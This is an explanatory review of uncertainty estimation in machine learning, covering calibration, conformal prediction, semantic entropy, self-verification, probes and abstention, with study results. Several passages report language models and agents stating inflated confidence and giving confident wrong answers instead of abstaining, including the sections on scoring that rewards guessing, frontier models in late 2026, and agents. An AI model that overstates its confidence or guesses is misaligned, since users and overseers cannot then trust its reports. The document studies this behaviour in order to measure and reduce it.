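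An exact Gaussian process compares every pair of training examples. Fitting time grows with the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the data makes fitting take about eight times as long. Computing the variance for a new input also gets slower as the training set grows, so developers use approximations for large datasets.

Similarity is also hard to define for images, since two photographs of the same object can have very different pixels. Developers can apply the Gaussian process to a neural network's internal features, but the network may give an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a training example. Spectral normalization reduces this problem by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input, which in suitable network designs helps preserve the distances between inputs.

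Wizgall and colleagues measured the effect on datasets for which they could calculate the true uncertainty. Estimates from SNGP, which uses spectral normalization, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true model uncertainty, compared with 0.38 for a similar method without it. The two methods also had different output layers, but adding spectral normalization to four other single-network methods raised their correlations by 0.10 to 0.11. It made no difference to ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, which rely on disagreement rather than distance.

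A simpler option is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average for each category, allowing for how widely each feature varies. It needs little computation beyond a normal prediction. But distance alone does not detect data uncertainty, because an ambiguous image can lie close to many training images. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score could not separate correct outputs from incorrect ones on ordinary ImageNet images, though it was good at detecting corrupted images of the kind they had tuned it on.

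### Quantile regression

For a numerical prediction, a model can output a range directly. In quantile regression it predicts chosen percentiles of the outcome, such as the 5th and the 95th, which together form a 90% prediction interval. To predict percentile τ, training minimises the pinball loss, where y is the true value and q is the prediction:

loss = τ (y − q) if y ≥ q

loss = (1 − τ) (q − y) if y < q

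For the 95th percentile, τ is 0.95. A prediction 10 units too low gives a loss of 9.5, and one 10 units too high gives a loss of 0.5. Because of this difference, the average loss is lowest when the true value exceeds the prediction 5% of the time.

The model produces the whole interval in one run. The interval is wide where outcomes in the training data vary a lot, so it captures data uncertainty. Where training examples are few, the predicted percentiles are based on little data, and the interval may be narrow and wrong. The percentiles can also cross, putting the lower bound above the upper one.

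### A comparison on ordinary data

The width of a prediction interval seems a natural uncertainty score, since a wide interval suggests a doubtful prediction. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, tested this on 18 sets of tabular data, using networks that output an interval and a single best estimate inside it. (They trained their intervals with a different loss from quantile regression.)

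Interval width identified large errors in the best estimate fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72. Part of this success is automatic, because the error cannot exceed the width when both the estimate and the true value lie inside the interval. Width was worse than chance at identifying intervals that missed the true value, with an AUROC of 0.38. These intervals tended to be narrow, so a system that withheld the widest intervals would have kept many of the ones that missed.

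Rubi and Katz then added an output to the network and trained it to identify which predictions to withhold. They compared it with interval width using a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses. The trained output did better on all 18 datasets, and in the median case it closed 87% of the gap between interval width and a perfect ranking. It also did better than the disagreement of a deep ensemble on every dataset. The benefit was largest where noise varied most between inputs, and it disappeared on problems with almost no noise. Rubi and Katz designed the winning method themselves, but the AUROC of 0.38 is a reason for caution about interval width even if a developer doesn't adopt their alternative.

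### Adding uncertainty to a trained network

Training ten large networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers also look for ways to estimate the model uncertainty of a single trained network. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026) presented a new method as a step towards AI that can report how wrong it might be. It is very probably the one in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026), which Wouter Edeling and Peter Coveney published the same month. Coveney and Highfield had co-written *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI* (2025).

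The method builds on the Laplace approximation, which measures how quickly the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If a change in the weights barely affects the loss, the data has not determined those weights well. The full calculation uses a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so the matrix for a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries.

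Edeling and Coveney keep only the few directions of change in which the loss rises fastest. The variance in direction j is:

σ_j² = 1 / (βλ_j + 1/σ₀²)

Here λ_j is the curvature of the loss in that direction, σ₀² is the variance before the model has seen any data, and β sets how much the data counts. The system draws random changes to the weights along these directions, runs the network with each changed set, and measures the spread of the outputs. The developer does not have to retrain the network, but each output requires many runs (1,000 in one test).

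In standard Bayesian statistics, β grows in proportion to the number of training examples. With a large dataset, the variance in the steepest directions shrinks almost to zero, and the method must include many flatter directions to make its intervals wide enough. Large changes along those flat directions can then distort the predictions. Edeling and Coveney instead base β on the average loss per example, which does not grow with the dataset.

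They tested both versions on 1,030 measurements of concrete strength, using a network with about a million weights. With their version, three directions were enough for 90% intervals to contain at least 90% of the held-out values. The standard version's intervals contained only about 60% of them, even with 50 directions.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Edeling and Coveney used the same held-out data to set up the method and to measure its success. They added directions until the intervals contained 90% of the held-out values. They also compared only two versions of their own approach and did not test it against ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. The variance no longer shrinks as the dataset grows, so it is not quite model uncertainty in the usual sense, which more data should reduce.

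The method also worked less well on a network that generates molecules as strings of characters. With unchanged weights, 8,692 of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules. With Edeling and Coveney's scaling, the number fell to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three. They describe this as a test of sensitivity, not an attempt to improve the network, and leave correcting overconfident language models to future work.

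### The dispute over separating the two uncertainties

Developers want to use separate estimates of data and model uncertainty to decide whether to take a new picture or ask an expert. This works only if each estimate responds to its own source of uncertainty, and Mucsányi and colleagues argue that existing estimates do not. They applied the entropy formula to 12 methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two estimates, so images with high estimated data uncertainty tended to have high estimated model uncertainty too.

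Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put this part at no more than 0.45, using a related formula. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) notes that, as a practical consequence, estimates of data uncertainty detected unfamiliar images about as well as estimates of model uncertainty did, and estimates of model uncertainty were just as good at predicting where human labellers disagreed.

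De Jong and colleagues reply that a high correlation does not prove failure, because accurate estimates will rise and fall together if the same images are both ambiguous and rare. They propose changing one source of uncertainty at a time. Training on less data should raise only model uncertainty, and randomly swapping labels should raise only data uncertainty.

An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet only partly separated model uncertainty from data uncertainty. The estimate of model uncertainty had a correlation of 0.97 with the errors caused by using less data, and only 0.02 with those caused by swapped labels. The estimate of data uncertainty tracked the swapped labels almost perfectly, but it also had an absolute correlation of 0.95 with the errors caused by using less data.

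The success with model uncertainty may not carry over to many real systems. In the ensemble that de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned from pretrained weights, each estimate had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the source it was supposed to ignore. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks for ImageNet, which may explain part of their result, but developers often use pretrained networks too. The test also averages over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the separation is right for an individual input, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge. A decision about one patient requires the separation to be right for that patient.

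Wizgall and colleagues, who include Mucsányi, generated the outcomes in their 13 datasets, so they could check uncertainty estimates for individual inputs. The true data uncertainty and the true spread of plausible models had a correlation of 0.42. The corresponding estimates had a correlation of 0.36 with deep ensembles and 0.50 with Monte Carlo dropout, neither far from the true correlation. By this measure, the two estimates are less entangled than the 2024 study suggested, although that study used classification datasets rather than numerical prediction.

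But two estimates can correlate with each other as they should and still be inaccurate. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true model uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Two methods based on Gaussian processes did best, and an evidential network was among the worst. All the methods tracked the spread of plausible models better than they tracked the model's full expected error, because they did not capture bias, such as the error from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

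*Can we trust our models?* (2026) discusses an argument that this bias makes model uncertainty impossible to estimate in general, because nobody can calculate the bias without knowing the truth. The paper argues that estimates can still be trustworthy locally if they meet a condition it calls epistemic calibration.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Textbooks describe model uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is neither due to noise nor reducible by more data of the same kind. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner that may or may not mirror its images, and all the training images come from older scanners. A single test image from the new scanner would show whether it mirrors them, but more images from the older scanners would not. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*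 (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that two categories, noise and model uncertainty, are too few for all the quantities researchers want to measure.

Researchers who still want two estimates increasingly compute them separately. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a proof that no calculation on a single set of predicted probabilities can distinguish the two uncertainties, as the scans with an average of 0.5 illustrate. It therefore trains a separate output to estimate data uncertainty, using an external measure of each input's ambiguity as the target. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also produces two scores and reports that one tracks the model's errors and the other tracks the input's ambiguity.

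Mucsányi and colleagues suggest combining two existing methods, each chosen for a specific task. A system could use the softmax score to flag probable errors on familiar inputs and the Mahalanobis distance to flag unfamiliar inputs, without labeling either score as data or model uncertainty. On ImageNet, the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15.

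## Estimating uncertainty in language model answers

A classifier assigns a probability to each answer on a fixed list, but a language model assigns probabilities to tokens (words or parts of words), which it writes one at a time. If asked for the capital of Australia, it might write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". If these have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the model gives the right answer at least 90% of the time, but no single wording has a probability above 0.4. A low probability for one wording can therefore mean that the model lacks the fact, or only that there are many ways to state it.

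Free text is also harder to grade, because the grader has to decide whether "about 1650" matches "1648". Researchers usually use another language model as the grader, which adds some noise to their results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) checked two graders against carefully reviewed labels for 240 replies. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, and a program that looked for the expected text agreed on 83.8%.

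### Sequence likelihood

The cheapest score uses the token probabilities that the model computes while writing. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the question q and the tokens before it. With logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log p(answer | q) = Σ log p(t_j | q, t_1, …, t_{j−1})

Every extra token lowers the sum of log probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, so they score lower than a single token with a probability of 0.5. If developers divide the sum by the number of tokens, the ten-token answer scores higher. But the average can be high even when the model gives a low probability to the one token that matters, such as the year in "The treaty was signed in 1648".

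### Confidence stated in words

A developer can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. This works with any chatbot, including commercial models whose token probabilities and internal activations outsiders can't see. However, the model generates this number as text, and ordinary training doesn't tie it to how often the model is right. In the small open models that Moon tested, stated confidence was mostly close to its maximum, so it could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

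### Agreement between samples and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks each token, and compare the answers. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer often produces arbitrary answers that contradict each other, a failure known as confabulation, according to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. When the answers are multiple-choice options or numbers, the system can use the self-consistency method, which counts how many samples match.

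Free text needs a comparison of meanings, which semantic entropy provides:

1. The system samples several answers to the question, often ten.
2. A smaller language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other. "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so these go in different clusters.
3. The system computes the entropy of the clusters, using each cluster's share of the samples as its probability.

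Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of a drug. Seven of ten samples give 5 mg in various wordings, two give 10 mg and one gives 50 mg. The semantic entropy is:

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

If the system compared wordings instead of meanings and all ten wordings differed, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Ten contradictory doses would have the same entropy.

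Now suppose all ten samples give 5 mg, but the correct dose is 0.5 mg. There is only one cluster, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. The entropy is also zero when all ten samples agree on a correct answer, so no entropy threshold can withhold the wrong answer and release the correct one. Ensembles have the same weakness when all their members make the same error.

Ten samples can also miss an uncommon answer. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten samples will contain it.

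### Self-verification

In self-verification, the system shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. The system doesn't rely on the written reply. It reads the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens "True" and "False" and computes:

confidence = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

Having a model judge its own answer takes a second pass through the model, so it should do better than the likelihoods available from the first. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tests this on five open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token and then judged that choice.

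On ARC-Challenge, self-verification separated the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for per-token likelihood. With errors limited to at most 10% of answered questions, self-verification raised the share of questions the model could answer from 0.9% to 46.3%. Two other models gained about 0.21 in AUROC. The remaining two showed no clear change. They answered only 28% of the questions correctly, little better than guessing among four options, so they had little knowledge to check against.

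On TruthfulQA, the same Qwen model's AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. The AUROC of TinyLlama, a small model, fell from 0.562 to 0.363, meaning it usually assigned higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. Rewording the prompt to present the check as an audit raised the smaller Qwen model's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

Phalod also tested the total likelihood of each option, without dividing by length. On TruthfulQA, this had a higher AUROC than self-verification for all five models and needed no second pass. The comparison isn't exact, because total likelihood can select a different option, and Phalod graded it on the options it selected. But which option is selected also matters to users. On ARC-Challenge, total likelihood ranked the larger Qwen model's errors less well than self-verification, yet when 80% of questions were answered, it produced fewer errors among those answers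 (23.5% compared with 27.1%).

The question sets may differ in their results because a model can detect a slip in its reasoning but not a falsehood it has learned. Phalod offers this as an interpretation, since the sets also differ in several other ways.

### Correctness probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers that the model's layers compute while processing text. To build a correctness probe, developers collect the model's answers to many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the label. The probe can use the activations from just before the answer begins, so the system can withhold an answer without generating it.

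*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with three others. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B (the last number in each name is the model's parameter count in billions). For each question, they graded one answer generated with little randomness and sampled ten more to calculate semantic entropy. They trained the probes on 70% of the questions, set thresholds on 15% and tested on the remaining 15% (about 150 questions per set).

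The models answered 52% to 72% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, 36% to 50% of BioASQ and only 17% to 23% of MedicalQA. Averaged over the four models, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was:

| Method | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood (per token) | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
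| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |

The semantic entropy probe uses the model's activations to predict whether semantic entropy would be high, which avoids sampling ten answers. Semantic entropy itself had the highest average score on all three datasets, but the best method varied by model. On TriviaQA, it scored higher than the correctness probe for Llama (0.884 to 0.813) but lower for Qwen (0.844 to 0.888).

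A large group of Qwen's TriviaQA answers had a semantic entropy of zero, which indicates high confidence, but many of them were wrong. The correctness probe gave different scores to answers within this group, often estimating a higher risk for the wrong ones.

Phillips and colleagues therefore combined the two scores with a logistic regression. They report consistent improvements in AUROC over entropy alone, but their detailed results are more mixed. Adding the correctness probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC in five of the 12 combinations of model and question set and lowered it in seven. Three of the five gains were with Qwen, including a rise from 0.844 to 0.910 on TriviaQA. The largest drop was with Ministral on MedicalQA, from 0.772 to 0.628. The correctness probe helped methods that need less computation much more, improving sequence likelihood in ten of the 12 combinations and the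 semantic entropy probe in nine.

Many of these changes could be noise, given only 150 test questions, but Ministral's loss is large. This is probably partly because the regression's weight for the probe was fitted on the same questions used to train the probe, and a probe is more accurate on those than on new ones. The researchers acknowledge this bias and call it mild.

They also set thresholds to keep the error rate among answered questions below targets from 5% to 30%. For Ministral on BioASQ, entropy methods alone could get the error rate below 15% only by answering very few questions, and adding the probe helped. But adding the probe to semantic entropy brought the actual error rate closer to the targets in only five of the 12 combinations. A developer would have to test the two methods together on the particular model and questions before relying on them.

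### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models give confident wrong answers partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They develop the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Some of a language model's errors originate in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text. The model can learn facts that follow a pattern, but birthdays are arbitrary. If a person's birthday appears only once in the training data, the model has little basis for choosing it over the other 364 days. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday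 facts appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer costs L points instead, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of:

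p − (1 − p)L

This is positive only when p > L / (1 + L). If L = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is 75% if L = 3 and 90% if L = 9.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on 4,326 short factual questions. A model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With OpenAI's GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%, but correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would therefore rank GPT-5 higher without the remedy, even though it makes about three times as many errors.

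When the researchers then stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the remedy improved the scores of all four models they tested (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) at every penalty. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose. But without the remedy, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Asking a model to abstain

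OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of this work, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. However, telling a model to abstain doesn't necessarily make it abstain on the right questions. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a prompt that told them to abstain if their chance of being correct was below a stated threshold.

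The format of the request affected abstention much more than the threshold did. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, and in the wrong direction. Without it, the same increase reduced abstention by 5.5 points.

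Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their decisions still barely followed the threshold.

Software outside the model can make that comparison reliably. Moon used self-verification scores, corrected them with labelled answers and released an answer only if the corrected score exceeded the threshold. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the system answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were correct. For these figures, Moon fitted the correction on the same collection of questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the system did worse at the 75% threshold than one that always abstained.

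### How training changes confidence

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers and then on preferences between pairs of answers. Moon used multiple-choice questions to compare four models before and after preference training. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened in all four, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Temperature scaling reversed most of this widening, leaving calibration about as good after preference training as before it.

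Training can also reward accurate confidence directly. For example, a model can state a confidence c and receive a reward of 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true probability that the answer is right. If that probability is 70%, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.70.

A model trained to state its confidence may learn to give only the average. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to state the corrected self-verification score as its confidence, and two of the three resulting versions stated 29% for about 99% of their answers. The stated confidence was less inflated than before, but giving almost every answer the same number doesn't help identify the wrong ones. The same training worked better on a Qwen model, which learned to use 14 different values.

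In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict their own success before attempting a question. They first had each model answer every question five times. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. During reinforcement learning, the model then received +1 for choosing correctly between solving the question itself and delegating it to a stronger system, and −1 for choosing wrongly.

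For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, this raised the F1 score on maths, averaged over the two choices, from 0.51 to 0.80. Self-consistency scored 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75, but both needed five complete answers. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, so the gain over a very simple method was modest. The trained model had the advantage of deciding before it solved anything, after about 151 tokens of reasoning. Results on science were weaker, with F1 scores between 0.57 and 0.69 across six models.

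This kind of training can also damage the ability the model is supposed to assess. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on only the correct choices, without reasoning, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance on maths and 20% on science, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning kept all of it.

Overall rates can conceal poor self-assessment. One fine-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model chose to solve 82.4% of the maths questions itself and could solve 81.8%. These rates nearly match, but the model often chose the wrong questions. Its decision about whether to attempt a question was correct only 79.0% of the time, less often than if it had attempted every question. The version trained with reinforcement learning decided correctly 87.8% of the time.

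Some training may not need labelled answers, which are expensive. In August 2026, *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* tested six open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using the models' own token probabilities to decide which questions they should learn to decline. On short factual questions, it found no detectable difference from training with labels.

### Calibration of frontier models in late 2026

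Most of these experiments used small models, because researchers can inspect and retrain them. Phillips and colleagues caution that larger frontier models may fail differently. Measurements of frontier models rely mainly on the confidence the models state and how often they abstain.

Overconfidence was greatest on the hardest task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. It resolved nine (10.3%), but had estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average. This was an unusually difficult test of self-assessment because no one knew in advance which conjectures the model could resolve.

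The more recent GPT-6 models are also overconfident on routine tasks. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol judged whether texts contained hallucinations, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 18 and 16 percentage points, respectively. Among the specialised decision models in the same study, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the choice of model explained only 15%. Calibration measured on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

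*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to pick the legal holding (the rule a court decision established) that fitted a case, or to abstain if none did. When no option was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Its confidence was still useful for ranking answers. Withholding answers with stated confidence below 90% substantially reduced the number of wrong picks, though finding a threshold that works requires labelled cases.

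Abstention varies a great deal between frontier models. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), originally contained 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and doesn't penalise abstention. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67, which implies it answered about 12% wrongly. It abstained or answered partially on the other 9%, so it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

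When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise abstained. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. But Carbon's net score was no higher than 64, so with so few wrong answers, it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Carbon might still be the better choice where an error does far more harm than an abstention. The hallucination rate alone can't show which model is better, since a model with only 1.7 billion parameters came third with 8%.

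Published hallucination rates also depend on how the developer measures them. OpenAI changed the rate it reported for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The rate for the previous model fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same revision. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance.

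Language models are not fully consistent even on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time, and *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a top score of 92.4%. A single correct answer to an easy question therefore does not prove that the model will answer it correctly the next time.

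### Long answers and agents

A long answer can be partly right, so one score for the whole text is of limited use. Semantic entropy is also harder to apply to long answers. Ten one-page summaries of a patient's history would rarely fully imply each other, so each could end up in its own cluster. The entropy would then be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, even if every summary were accurate.

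A system can split an answer into separate claims and score each one. A doctor could then check a doubtful dose without rereading the whole answer. But the chance that the entire answer is correct may be much lower than the confidence in any one claim. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

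Errors in real text are seldom independent. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right could be anywhere from 60%, if no two are ever wrong together, to 98%, if they are always wrong together. Well-calibrated confidence in each claim doesn't distinguish these cases, so developers also have to test whether confidence in complete answers is well calibrated.

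Confidence in each step can be misleading for multi-step agents, which search, run programs or take other actions before they finish. An agent that reads the wrong patient's file in step 2 may carry out steps 3 to 20 correctly and with high confidence, because each step is consistent with that file. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, so multiplying the steps' success rates may underestimate the chance that the whole task succeeds. Running the whole task ten times to compare results takes about ten times as much computation, and it may be impossible if the agent sends messages or changes records.

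There is little evidence yet on how well agents estimate their own errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured agents' stated confidence when answering questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

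When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 answers a confidence of at least 90%, and about 22 of them were wrong. The study lists five answers with lower confidence, of which four were wrong. Low confidence was therefore informative, but it was so rare that referring every answer below 90% to a person would have caught only four of about 26 errors.

Phillips and colleagues tested only short answers and left open whether their findings extend to long texts or multi-step reasoning. Phalod leaves the same question open for self-verification, including for agents that use tools. A hospital that wants an agent to prepare discharge letters would need to measure errors on complete letters, because a good AUROC on trivia questions is weak evidence that the same uncertainty score will detect a wrong dose in a letter.

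## Calibration and conformal prediction

Raw uncertainty scores are not reliable probabilities of error, but developers can interpret them using a set of labelled cases called a calibration set. Calibration uses these cases to convert a score into a probability that the output is correct. Conformal prediction uses them to build a prediction set or interval that contains the true answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%.

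### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p that it states:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Few outputs have exactly the same confidence, so developers sort them into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. For a calibrated system the points lie on the diagonal, and for an overconfident one they lie below it. Here is an invented example with 1,000 outputs:

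| Confidence bin | Outputs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs n_b in each bin b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (0.10 here).

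ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a low ECE can be badly misleading. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example roughly like this one. A model estimates the chance of a disease from one blood measurement, and its estimates rise steadily from 0.48 to 0.52 as the measurement rises. Everyone in the middle half of the measurements has the disease and nobody else does. With one bin below 0.5 and one above, half of the people in each bin are ill and the average estimates are 0.49 and 0.51, so the ECE is only 0.01. But at any single estimate, either everyone is ill or nobody is, so the calibration error without bins is 0.5.

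Narrower bins would expose the problem, but each would contain fewer cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a model's outputs vary continuously, a developer cannot certify a low unbinned calibration error from any finite test set without further assumptions. They also give a formula for an upper limit on the binned error. A developer who measures this error on 1,000 cases can be 95% confident that the true value is no more than 7.7 percentage points higher. With 10,000 cases, the margin is 2.4 points.

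### Temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that this was no longer true of the larger networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the average confidence of an old five-layer network was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%.

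Networks become overconfident partly because training continues to reward higher confidence after they have learned to classify nearly all their training images correctly. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse. Deeper and wider networks also tended to be worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause. Overconfidence is still common, as the results for the GPT-6 models show.

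The remedy that worked best on the image tasks was temperature scaling, which divides every logit z_k by the same number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Dividing logits of 4, 2 and 0 by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, which lowers the top probability from 0.87 to 0.67. The category with the highest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Developers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest total of −log p(true label) on the calibration set. This total penalises confident mistakes heavily. A probability of 0.01 for the true label adds 4.6, while a probability of 0.2 adds 1.6. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), temperature scaling is arguably the most common calibration method, and the best temperature is typically above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident.

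For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. More flexible methods did less well:

- Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on the calibration set. It reduced the ECE to 2.66%.
- Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that can only go up as the original confidence rises. It reduced the ECE to 4.99%.
- Matrix scaling lets every logit affect every other one. With 100 categories it has about 10,000 numbers to fit, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 images to fit them on. It raised the ECE to 25.49%.

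A single temperature cannot correct errors in opposite directions. If a model is 10 points overconfident for older patients and 10 points underconfident for the same number of younger ones, the best temperature may be close to 1, which would leave both errors in place. Developers therefore have to draw reliability diagrams for separate groups as well.

Temperature scaling, like most corrections, does little to improve ranking quality. It adds no information about which outputs are wrong, although with more than two categories it can reorder some cases, because the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the others.

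### Perfect calibration without useful scores

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in finding errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a model which always outputs the overall frequency of an outcome is perfectly calibrated. Likewise, if a classifier is right in 95% of cases and gives every output a confidence of 95%, its ECE is zero. But wrong outputs have the same confidence as right ones, so the AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold releases either all outputs or none.

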